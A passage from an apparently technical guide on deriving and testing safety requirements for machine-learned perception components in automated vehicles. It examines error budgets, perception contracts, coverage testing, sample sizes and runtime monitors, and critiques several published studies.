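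The calculated error limit of 2.7% requires an accuracy of 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues lower this target to 0.889 after weighing it against safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results, which they do not report. The lower target allows errors in 11.1% of images, about four times the calculated limit.

The recall and precision targets also don't guarantee an error rate of at most 2.7%. Most images from a well-marked highway contain a marking. If all of them did, a model that only just met both targets would be wrong in about 9% of images. Its error rate would stay within 2.7% only if fewer than about 29% of the images contained markings.

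The calculation also mixes units, because the car's limit is a rate per hour and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability that one particular run of images fails. The camera takes 360,000 images per hour, and a run can start at almost any of them. Even if the images were independent, a model that reported no line in 79.8% of them would produce about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ runs of 94 such images per hour, thousands of times the limit for the whole car. Reducing that rate to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would lower the permitted share of no-line images only to about 70%, because the calculation raises the share to the 94th power. Assuming independence is therefore a more serious problem than omitting the conversion to hours.

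The position target has a different unit problem. The study limits the mean squared error to 0.66 m, but squared distances are measured in square metres. If the team reads the limit as 0.66 m², it permits a typical error of √0.66 ≈ 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m allowed for perception. The matching limit would be 0.66² ≈ 0.44 m². Even this limit would not prevent large errors. A model could be exact in half of the images and 0.9 m off in the other half, and still have a mean squared error of about 0.41 m².

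In their short paper, Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full derivations, the specification of PODs and the data set requirements to later work. The published targets apply only to the starting POD, and the paper does not show how to divide the hourly allowance among the others. A team can follow the chain as a model of traceability, because each target has a stated reason and a link to the requirement above it, but it should not copy the numbers. For runs of missing lines, the team would do better to keep the limit in its original form, as a permitted number per hour of runs longer than 0.94 seconds, and count those runs in recorded drives.

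Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that some failures do not fit a probability limit. A gap in the training data may cause the model to fail every time on a certain kind of road. They require developers to eliminate such failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals one that they can reproduce. "Reproduce" needs a definition, because a fixed network normally gives the same output for the same image, so in the strictest sense developers can reproduce every failure. A workable rule would apply to failures that recur across different images of the same kind of situation.

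### Why one average target fails

Suppose the detector may miss 2% of lines. It misses 1% by day and 20% at night, and 95% of the driving takes place by day. The average is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

so the detector passes. Someone who drives only at night still has a car that misses one line in five. The average also changes with the mix of driving: if half of it took place at night, the same detector would miss 10.5%.

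*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations and gives the component a separate guarantee in each. It then weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs to obtain an overall figure. Engineers can inspect the result for a single situation, such as night, and still use the overall figure in the safety case. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation. It also combines beliefs about separate conditions, such as rain and wind, as if they were independent. Rain and wind often occur together, so a team that has records of the combinations should use those records instead.

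Separate guarantees still need separate limits, and these can take account of exposure and severity. Exposure is how often a situation occurs, and severity here means how likely an error is to cause harm. The total risk is the sum over all situations of

exposure × miss rate × severity.

Suppose a missed line is four times as likely to cause harm at night, perhaps because the supervising driver notices the problem later. Counting a daytime miss as 1 and a nighttime miss as 4, the detector in the example scores

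0.95 × 1% × 1 + 0.05 × 20% × 4 = 4.95%,

and fails a 2% limit on total risk. The team can divide that 2% between day and night in different ways.

| Rule for dividing the risk | Limit by day | Limit at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night each get half of the total risk | 1.05% misses | 5% misses |
| Each hour of driving carries the same risk | 2% misses | 0.5% misses |

Both rules give the same total, but the night limits differ by a factor of ten. Under the first rule, a rare situation gets a looser limit only because it is rare, and an hour of night driving is 19 times as risky as an hour of day driving. The second rule protects people who often drive at night, but it requires the best performance where the team probably has the least data. A sensible compromise is to limit the total and cap the risk per hour in each situation. The team can attach the resulting limits to its PODs.

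In a stop-sign example, Hawkins starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and considers exposure, which is how many signs the car is likely to pass in that distance. If one miss were permitted, a car that passed 500 signs could miss 0.2% of them, but a car on city routes with 2,000 signs could miss only 0.05%. A permitted miss rate based on an average route would therefore be too high for a car that stays in the city.

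The team derives the component's requirement from the car's braking distance and the number of images the car needs to recognise each sign. The component must detect the stop sign in the correct place in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it. If the team pools all its images, this requirement has the same weakness as the day-and-night average. A model that detects 19 of 20 signs in every image of them and never detects the twentieth scores 95%, but the car would miss 5% of the signs. The team should therefore count missed signs as well as missed images.

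Hawkins also requires the probability of reporting a false sign to be below 1% per image. If the camera took 30 images per second, a component that barely met this limit would report a false stop sign about every three seconds on average. The requirement can work only if a later component ignores brief detections, so the team must write a requirement for that component too.

### Requiring six detections in twelve images

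Engineers can calculate how many detections a component is allowed to miss when it has several chances to detect the same object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots still look for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and permits 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates part of this rate to the sign detector. After an adjustment for the expected number of signs per flight, the detector is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

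The detector has 12 images to find each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, and detection can start 85 m from the sign. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels about 46 m in that time, and braking takes another 20 m. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which would be enough for 12 images at ten per second.

Software after the model confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

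P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 12 images. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets a stricter requirement of 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted rate. A detector that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

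The model's target depends on how many detections the software requires. By the same formula, the model could miss about 17% of images if the software required 5 detections, but only about 8% if it required 7. A lower threshold makes it easier for false detections to trigger a warning, but the derivation does not account for them. It assumes that nothing near the runway resembles a "No Entry" sign, that the camera works properly, and that no data are lost or corrupted in transit. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

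The main difficulty is again that misses may not be independent. If low sun makes a sign unreadable in one image, it will probably do so in most of the 12. In the extreme case, the model detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. A model with a miss rate of 0.1 per image would then miss 10% of the signs, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody uses the assumption to verify them. The team must test the finished component on realistic image sequences, against both the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the per-image limit. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the per-image limit alone does little to establish safety. Developers can use it as a first target, but whether the component is good enough depends on how many signs it misses.

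One of the derived requirements also seems too strict given the others. It limits the miss ratio in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows only two misses. A model with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed that limit in about one set in nine, though the software would still confirm the sign in nearly all of those sets. A team that adopts the method should decide whether to treat the ratio as a pass-or-fail limit or as a warning.

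Pai also explains what a failure probability means for a model that always gives the same output for the same image. The randomness comes from the images the model receives, and its failure probability is the total probability of the images it gets wrong. The figure is therefore meaningful only with a description of how often each kind of image occurs. For example, a detector's failure rate can change with the share of night driving even if the detector stays the same. In aviation, engineers have traditionally applied failure probabilities to hardware and relied on a rigorous development process for software, so the method also requires them to accept a model's errors as an event in the fault tree.

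### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids the question of how errors are distributed. It specifies which outputs are acceptable for each true position of the car, based on what the steering controller would do with them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with a set of safe states R, such as positions within the lane from which the car can stay in the lane. The contract M gives a set of permitted outputs M(x) for each state x, and it must meet two conditions:

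- **Conformance:** in every state in R and every listed environment, the component's output is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the car is in R and the controller receives any output in M(x), the car's next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it never leaves.

In a simplified lane-centering example of how the contract sets limits, the car must stay within 0.95 m of the lane centre. At each step, the controller corrects half of the reported distance from the centre, and wind can then push the car up to 0.2 m.

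If the car is in the centre, the reported position is allowed to be wrong by up to 1.5 m. With an error that large, the controller moves the car 0.75 m in the wrong direction, the wind adds 0.2 m, and the car is just inside its limit. If the car is 0.95 m to the right, a report that puts it too close to the centre is allowed to be wrong by only 0.55 m. The controller then receives an offset of 0.40 m and moves the car back by 0.20 m, which the wind cancels. A report that puts the car too far to the right is allowed to be wrong by up to 2.45 m.

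With these numbers, a uniform limit of 0.66 m would be unnecessarily strict at the centre and too loose near the line. The contract remains valid even if the worst permitted error occurs at every step, so the team does not need to assume that errors are independent or short-lived.

In return, the team needs an accurate model of the car and its controller, and a list of the environments in which the contract applies. The list brings back the problem of unlisted situations. Conformance is harder to establish than correctness, and a proof of correctness does not guarantee the car's safety when the detector breaks the contract. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier research on a vision-based lane-keeping system proved correctness by analysing the program, but checked conformance only against data.

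Miao and colleagues used the idea to correct perception errors while the car was driving. The car's true position is unknown on the road, so they reversed the contract to give, for each perception output, the set of states that could have produced it. A neural network learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. The controller then acted as if the car were in the most dangerous state in the set.

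They tested this in a simulator on three road layouts, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, which gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the learned detectors, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average driving time by 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the learned set. On separate test data, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires it to do so every time.

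The three controllers used the same detectors and correction method, and each had 15 unsafe scenarios. The correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third. A limit on the detector's error is therefore valid only for the controller it was derived for, and the team has to derive it again if someone replaces the steering software.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and safeguards during operation. Only 8.5% of the labels it assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system. Safety was the most common guarantee, but many papers did not state how well the sensors or detectors had to work for it to hold. A team that takes a proof from the literature should check how much perception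 error the proof tolerates. If the paper does not state this, the proof may assume perfect perception.

For the lane detector, a team could set the permitted position error in a contract and use a count over several images to decide when the tracker should accept a new line. Neither determines how often the detector may break the contract. The team still has to derive that rate from the car's hourly limit and measure how often the detector breaks the contract in each situation.

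### How practitioners break requirements down

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked 19 practitioners from five companies how they derive a component's requirements from the system's. The practitioners included system architects, machine learning engineers, testers and safety engineers, and they took part in seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. Breaking down requirements came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants discussed it.

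Some participants described a process much like the York chain. One started with a limit of one collision in a billion hours, drew up an architecture and divided the requirement among its parts in ever smaller steps. Another rejected this approach, arguing that no set of requirements could capture how an autonomous vehicle should behave. That participant's team would begin with a few obvious requirements and learn the rest from road tests. A team can combine the two approaches if it treats the first numbers as provisional and revises them after testing.

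Participants found the process hardest at the steps closest to the model. They could often estimate the accuracy a function needed, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their labels. To work that out, they had to know how the software used the labels, and each translation between teams could lose information. In the lane-centering chain, for example, the 0.66 m limit applies to the car's estimated position, but an annotator needs a tolerance in pixels. Converting the limit to pixels has to account for distance, because a pixel covers more road far ahead than near the car.

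The interviewees also had trouble choosing numerical targets. One asked whether 100% recall would be good enough if precision was only 50%. It would not be good enough for a lane detector that sends its lines straight to the tracker, because half of the reported lines would be false. It might be if another component could reliably reject the false lines. One interviewee said that the people who use a component's output know best what they need, and that most negotiation takes place with them. The detector team should therefore ask the tracker team how many false lines it can reject and how long it can manage without a line before anyone sets recall or precision targets.

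Habibullah and colleagues recruited interviewees through open calls to the Swedish automotive industry and their own contacts. The interviewees could not reveal their companies' actual targets, so the interviews show where practitioners have difficulty but not whether the numbers in published derivations resemble those in real projects. The interviews also took place before the York study and Pai's paper appeared.

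Some clients had set requirements that were precise but impossible to meet with the data they supplied. Deriving requirements from the car can also produce an impossible target, because nothing in the derivation ensures that a model can reach it. The team then has to change the system, for example by lowering the speed limit for lane centering, shrinking the ODD or adding a second source of information. One participant described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel so that each could have a reasonable requirement. If a camera and a map each gave the wrong lane in one hour out of 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which would match the York limit of 10⁻⁸. In new roadworks, however, the camera may follow the old lines while the map still shows the old lane, so the team cannot assume the errors are independent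 and multiply the two probabilities.

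## Testing the component across its situations

To test the requirement "In rain, the lane detector shall detect lane markings", a tester has to choose a situation, an input, an expected output and a pass limit. Each choice depends on a part of the function statement that the requirement lacks.

### Writing one test

"Rain" is an unclear situation to test because it covers anything from a few drops on the windscreen to spray that hides the road. A tester of conventional software would divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then try one example from each class and a few at the boundaries. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that these methods do not carry over to trained models. A detector that works at 1 millimetre of rain an hour may fail at 2, and nobody knows in advance where its behaviour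 changes. The tester therefore needs the image-level conditions from the component's operational design domain (ODD).

The lane tracker can bridge isolated misses, so the tester needs video to find out how long the misses last. Single photographs would be enough if every miss mattered equally. A tester who does not know that the tracker uses the component's output has no reason to ask for video. The images must also be new to the model. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for test data that are separate from the training data, and for evidence on every defined operating scenario.

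Suppose the video shows a lorry covering the left line for two seconds. Without a definition of "visible", the tester cannot say whether the detector should report a line there.

To set the pass limit, the tester needs to know which errors endanger the car. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that compares the mean sideways error of a detected lane with a threshold derived from the widths of the lane and the car. Once the error reaches 80% of the threshold, the score also depends on whether the detected lane extends into oncoming traffic and how fast a collision there would be. A limit based on this score reflects the danger better than a pixel tolerance does, but a mean can hide a large error at one point along the lane.

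The longer function statement for the lane detector settles most of these questions, but a tester planning tests from it can find two more faults before running the detector. If the detector finds two candidates for one side, it must report both and raise a conflict flag. The statement doesn't define the output for three candidates, which two rounds of roadworks could leave on a road, so "two" should read "two or more". The detector must also send a confidence value, but the team never defined what a value of 0.8 means, so no value could be wrong. The team could require that about 80% of the lines reported with a confidence near 0.8 match the labels.

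### Four kinds of test and their oracles

| Test | What serves as the oracle | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test set | Lines that annotators drew | Situations without labels, and mistakes the annotators share |
| Metamorphic test | A required relation between the outputs before and after a known change | Whether either output is correct |
| Simulation | The positions from which the simulator drew the scene | Whether real roads and cameras give the same result |
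| Whole-system test | The car's behaviour, such as its distance from the lane centre | Whether the detector was right or another component made up for its errors |

Labelled images are the most direct test of whether the detector finds real lines, though disagreement between annotators limits that test. Labelling also takes time, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating automated driving, especially where complete labels are unavailable.

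A metamorphic test avoids labels by checking how the output responds to a change in the input. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who does not know the value of sin(x) can still check that sin(−x) = −sin(x). The invariants and equivariants in a partial specification, such as the one for mirrored road images, can serve as the relations to check.

The tester still has to set a tolerance. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested networks that steer from camera images, found that requiring exactly the same steering angle after a change to the image produces many false alarms, while a loose limit misses real errors. It therefore allows a squared deviation of up to λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, where the tester chooses λ. This lets a less accurate network deviate more. If its original mean squared error is four times as large, the permitted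 deviation doubles. For the lane detector, a tolerance derived from the car's limits would avoid allowing larger deviations for a less accurate network.

Some relations add or remove an object. In *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), the test program inserts a vehicle into recorded sensor data and checks that the output contains the earlier detections plus the new one. A lane-detector team could paint a second line into a road image and expect the earlier lines, the new line and a conflict flag. If the detector missed the far side of the lane in both the original and the edited image, the test would still pass.

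A simulator provides labels automatically, but the model has to respond to its images as it would to real ones. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They first tried adding fog to clear images with a standard formula. This fog matched the simulator's own fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 for the road area, but the network reacted far more strongly to it. Fog that looks about right can therefore give the wrong test result. The network might also react differently to the simulator's fog than to real fog, and the study included no real driving to rule that out.

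A whole-system test has a simpler oracle because nobody has to define a visible line. The car in this study was 2.164 m wide and drove in a 3.5 m lane, so its centre had to stay within 0.668 m of the lane centre. But a pass is valid only for the tested conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues drove at 20 mph (8.94 m/s). In their vehicle model, the sideways drift from a constant steering error grows with the square of the speed. At the 31 m/s of the York lane-centering study, the same error held for the same time would move a similar car about 12 times as far sideways.

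### Covering combinations

Coverage measures which of the listed situations appear in a test set. For the 72 combinations of weather, light, road surface and marking, a team might settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of attribute values appears at least once. The four kinds of weather and three light levels form 12 pairs, and a test case can contain only one of them, so the team needs at least 12 cases. These 12 are enough, if the team leaves out rain on a dry road:

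| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Dry, solid line | Wet, dashed line | Snow-covered, solid line |
| Rain | Wet, solid line | Snow-covered, dashed line | Wet, dashed line |
| Fog | Snow-covered, dashed line | Dry, solid line | Wet, solid line |
| Falling snow | Wet, dashed line | Snow-covered, solid line | Dry, dashed line |

The table includes fog at dusk, fog on a wet road, and dusk on a wet road, but never all three together, so a detector that fails only in that combination would pass. The method also needs a fixed list of values, so the team must first divide continuous quantities into ranges, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. "Wet", like "rain", then covers a range of conditions that the tests treat as the same.

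The pass rate over such a set does not estimate how often the component fails in use, because a third of the cases in the table take place at night even if night accounts for only 5% of the driving. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) demonstrated this problem in a small experiment with an object detector, where pass rates from test sets that covered all combinations of two, three or four attributes did not reproduce the developer's quality figures.

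In their camera study, Shahbeigi and colleagues apply coverage to requirements by listing each combination of camera faults as a row in a grid and treating each row as a POD. Their example requirement is that a detector must locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away under all the conditions in the named PODs. In the grid for faults that arise in use, the first row is a camera with none of these faults. The last row is a misplaced camera on a vehicle that has had an impact, with a contaminated, heavily obstructed and badly scratched lens.

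The five grids have 252 rows in total, but no row combines faults from different grids. A scratched lens and a sensor saturated with light are in different grids, so a team could cover all 252 rows without testing a scratched lens in low sun.

The study does not test whether covering the rows finds faults. In 2019, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* reviewed earlier work on situation coverage and found little evaluation of how well it finds faults.

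### How many cases a miss rate requires

Suppose the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses the line in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. The team needs enough cases to bring this down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

It therefore needs 2,995 cases without a miss. To show the same for each of the 72 combinations, it needs

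72 × 2,995 = 215,640.

If the team instead spread one set of 2,995 cases evenly over the combinations, each would get about 42. Forty-two cases without a miss show only that the miss rate in that combination is below about 7%. The 12 pairwise cases give even less statistical evidence, but they may reveal a serious fault much sooner.

A good detector can easily fail the zero-miss test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of processing 2,995 cases without a miss. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore calculates sample sizes that give a sufficiently good perception system at least an 80% chance of passing.

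With more test cases, the team can allow some misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images with stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. A detector exactly at the 0.2% limit would miss 200 on average, but the test must be stricter to give such high confidence. The calculation is valid only if the images are a representative sample of stop signs on public streets in Germany, where the detector will operate.

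A test for missed lines needs a matching test for false lines, because a detector that reports a line everywhere never misses one. Developers can deliberately tune a component to report too many lines. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers it reasonable to assume that developers have calibrated their system to pass the test.

### Why video frames are not separate cases

The York study's camera takes 100 images per second, so it records 2,995 images in about 30 seconds, which is about 930 m of road at motorway speed. If the paint on this stretch is fresh and the sun is behind the car, the detector may find the lines in every image. The team would then have tested one stretch of road in one kind of light and learned very little about other roads.

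The same problem arises in conventional software testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accounts in its calculation for doubt about whether the tests are independent, because related tests can make a failure-free result likely even when the failure probability is above the limit.

The team should count cases in the unit that the requirement uses. Pai limits failures to confirm a "No Entry" sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, so one operation is one case, however many images it contains. By the formula above, the team would need 14,978 operations without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. For the lane detector, a case could be a separate stretch of road, which counts as a failure if the detector loses the line for longer than the tracker can bridge. Stretches from one drive may share the same weather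 and dirty windscreen, so the team should spread them over different drives.

What counts as one case can decide whether a data set supports any conclusion. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested car detectors on laser-scanner data from two widely used collections, KITTI and nuScenes. The detectors discard uncertain detections, and each target limits the average share of wrong detections among the rest. When they counted each continuous recording as one case, neither collection had enough cases to show that a detector met any of the targets, despite their many thousands of frames.

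### When evidence from one situation counts in another

A team that cannot run 215,640 cases will want to use evidence from one situation in another. It can pool the cases if the detector fails at the same rate in both. If one situation is at least as hard as the other, an upper limit on the failure rate in the harder one also holds for the easier one. If the team knows how often each situation occurs, it can test them in those proportions and estimate the overall failure rate, though that rate is again the misleading average. The team needs to justify each of these assumptions separately.

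Patel and Jung developed a test of whether a result from one condition carries over to another. They choose the cut-off for uncertain detections in one condition, such as clear weather, and apply it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then check whether the target is met there, is missed, or cannot be judged from the data. They found failures at far distance, in rain and between two separately trained detectors when they counted the data in frames, but found none when they counted it in recordings. Counting frames overstates the evidence, so these failures are better treated as a warning than as a measurement.

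In rain, a common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections did not get worse, so a team that watched only this measure would have missed the problem. Cut-offs that did meet the target after a transfer discarded most of the correct detections. A detector that reports almost no cars makes few false reports, so Patel and Jung require every positive result to be reported with the share of correct detections that remain.

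A network that copes with clear air and dense fog may still fail in conditions between the two. To check such intermediate conditions, Ghalan and colleagues blended a clear image with a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same position, using a number from 0 to 1 to set the strength of the blend. From the network's weights, they calculated a range that contains the steering output at every strength. They did this for 133 positions on one road. Ten strengths at each position would have produced 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving.

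The researchers found a network whose worst case was at an intermediate strength, so testing only the two ends of the range would have passed it. They describe the evidence for failures between test cases as preliminary. The guarantee applies only to the blends. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a half-strength blend may not look like fog of half the density.

### Testing a pedestrian-braking system by situation

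Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out much of this process on a complete system and published the results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and a trained detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that look unlike the training data, mainly to prevent braking for harmless objects. The ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

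For the final test of the model, a separate team used 208,884 images from simulated scenes. The scenes contained cubes, pyramids and three human figures that were absent from the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The images came from only 1,888 scenes, 616 for each figure and 20 for each shape. A script varied speed, angle and distance in fixed steps, so the scenes were not a random sample either.

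A detection counted as correct if its box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. This oracle may not match what the system needs. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the model boxed part of a pedestrian with an overlap of 0.3. This counts as a false detection, although braking would be right if that person were in the car's path.

The component had to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m. The model alone made 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images, so it failed the second requirement. Adding the safety cage reduced this to 0.15, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. Their results for individual situations are less reassuring. The miss rates below are calculated from their counts.

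| Part of the test set | Missed by the model alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians, at any distance | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male figure | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Female figure | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Pedestrians at the edge of the image, whom Borg and colleagues call occluded, have a miss rate three times the 7% limit. The model alone missed 165 of them, the same number as its total misses within 50 m, which suggests that every close miss was a pedestrian entering or leaving the view. They make up only about 1% of the pedestrians within 50 m, so they hardly affect the average. Borg and colleagues expected this weakness and recorded it in their log of erroneous behaviour. One of the robustness requirements is that the component perform as required in all situations within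 the ODD, but it does not make clear whether the 7% limit applies to each situation or only to the average. The component fails the limit under the first reading, and the robustness requirement adds little under the second.

The safety cage raised the number of missed images of the male figure from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the female figure rose only from 74 to 87. The only man in this test set was the construction worker, so we cannot tell whether sex or clothing caused the difference. The cage probably rejected him because none of the training figures wore work clothes. In operation, once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake can make the system ignore a pedestrian permanently. Most misses of the child occurred beyond 80 m, outside the range the requirements cover.

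Two of the tests do not match their written requirements. Under one requirement, the component may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test allowed 3%. With the safety cage, the result was 2.3%, so the component passed the test without meeting the requirement.

The other mismatch is in the requirement for 93% "accuracy" within 80 m. The test divides the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those of only a cube or a pyramid. The model scored 96.1%, although it found 99.9% of the pedestrians. About 5,300 more images of cubes and pyramids would have lowered the same model's score below 93%. If the requirement instead set a minimum share of pedestrians found, the result would not depend on how many images of shapes the test included.

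For the whole-system tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed to 25 scenarios, which they describe as covering every pair. But six appearances and five angles form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. The published list contains 21 of the 30, and only one figure comes straight towards the car. For harmless objects, they reduced 324 combinations to 13 scenarios, none with a stationary object, although "stationary" was one of the speeds. A short program that counts the pairs in the finished list would have found both gaps.

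The system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and for none of the harmless objects. The results were the same when the team varied the numbers by up to 10%. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, they would show only that the system fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of cases.

The car still hit the pedestrian twice. Both runs passed because the test required the system to brake, not to avoid a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. They would have met in about a second, long enough for hard braking to cut the speed by several metres per second. The recorded delay before braking was zero, but it was measured from the radar's first report of an imminent collision. A late report would explain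 the result, and the test could not detect one. A limit on impact speed would have failed the run and prompted someone to look for the cause.

SMIRK also shows how much a simulator leaves out. Only the clouds changed without a script, and nothing appeared on the road unless the team put it there, so the test set contains few of the objects that a real detector might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature.

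### Using AI models to write and check tests

Writing precise requirements and sorting thousands of images by situation take people a long time. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes two companion tools that use AI models for this work. REACT would turn ordinary English into formal requirements and test cases. SemaLens would use vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, to generate test images and check which situations a test set covers.

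In one example, an experimental NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model proposes several precise readings of this English requirement. The engineer accepts or rejects example sequences of events on which the readings differ, until one reading remains. The tool translates this reading into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and then into a small program that checks a sequence of images.

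The program's output depends on whether the rover is on the path and whether it has met the cone. CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well each image matches a caption for each condition, and a score above 0.4 counts as "true". In the published sequence, the program reports that the requirement is satisfied from the third image onward. This shows that the parts can work together on one example. Mavridou and colleagues describe their work as a research idea paper and present the coverage measurement and image generation as aims.

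Having the engineer choose between readings safeguards the requirement's wording, provided the right reading is among the proposals. The images have no comparable check. Mavridou and colleagues do not report how often CLIP's answers were correct or why they chose 0.4, and they acknowledge that such models still have difficulty with complex spatial relationships, which the lane detector depends on. A checking model would have to distinguish an old line beside a new one from two ordinary lane edges, and falling snow from snow on the road.

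Errors in the checking model matter most for rare situations. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images show a snow-covered road. A model that recognises 90% of them finds 45. If it also wrongly reports snow in 2% of the other 9,950 images, it adds 199 false positives. The coverage report lists 244 images as showing snow-covered roads, but only 18% of them do, so the team may stop collecting such images too early.

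People therefore still have to check the checking model. For each situation, they would label a random sample of the images the model selected and a sample of those it rejected, using the same definitions as in the lane detector's own tests. The first sample shows how many selected images are wrong, and the second gives an idea of how many the model missed. This takes far less labelling than sorting all 10,000 images by hand, but the team has to repeat it whenever the camera, the captions or the checking model changes.

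## Detecting unlisted situations and revising the definition in operation

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to list, and a car in daily use will meet others. A runtime monitor, such as SMIRK's safety cage, checks during operation whether a component is within its intended conditions or behaving acceptably. When a monitor raises an alarm, the car must respond, for example by letting the tracker carry the last lines forward or by handing control back to the driver. Engineers can then study the recording and correct the definition.

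### What a runtime monitor can check

| Monitor | What it compares | Lane-detection case it catches | Case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions monitor | Measured conditions with the ODD | Night has fallen, and the ODD allows only daylight | Low sun on wet asphalt hides the paint, although rain and light are both within their limits |
| Input monitor | The camera image with the training data | Mud on the lens makes the image far darker than the training images | A shiny tar seam looks like a line in an image of ordinary brightness and sharpness |
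| Model monitor | The model's uncertainty, internal values or outputs with what is normal for it | A reported line jumps half a metre between two images | The detector steadily and confidently reports the edge of a wheel track in snow |

The rules in a conditions monitor are easy to review, but they cover only attributes that the team listed and the car can measure. An input monitor can react to something nobody listed if it changes the image enough, but the monitor cannot determine whether the change affects the model's output. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, added simulated raindrops to pictures for an image classifier. Only some drops changed the classification, and nobody could predict which ones.

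A model monitor checks for signs of an actual error, but a model can be wrong with high confidence. For example, all three monitors could miss removed lane lines beside new ones on a dry motorway at noon. The team would then learn of the situation only from the driver or a recording of the car's path.

### The ODD and the training data have different boundaries

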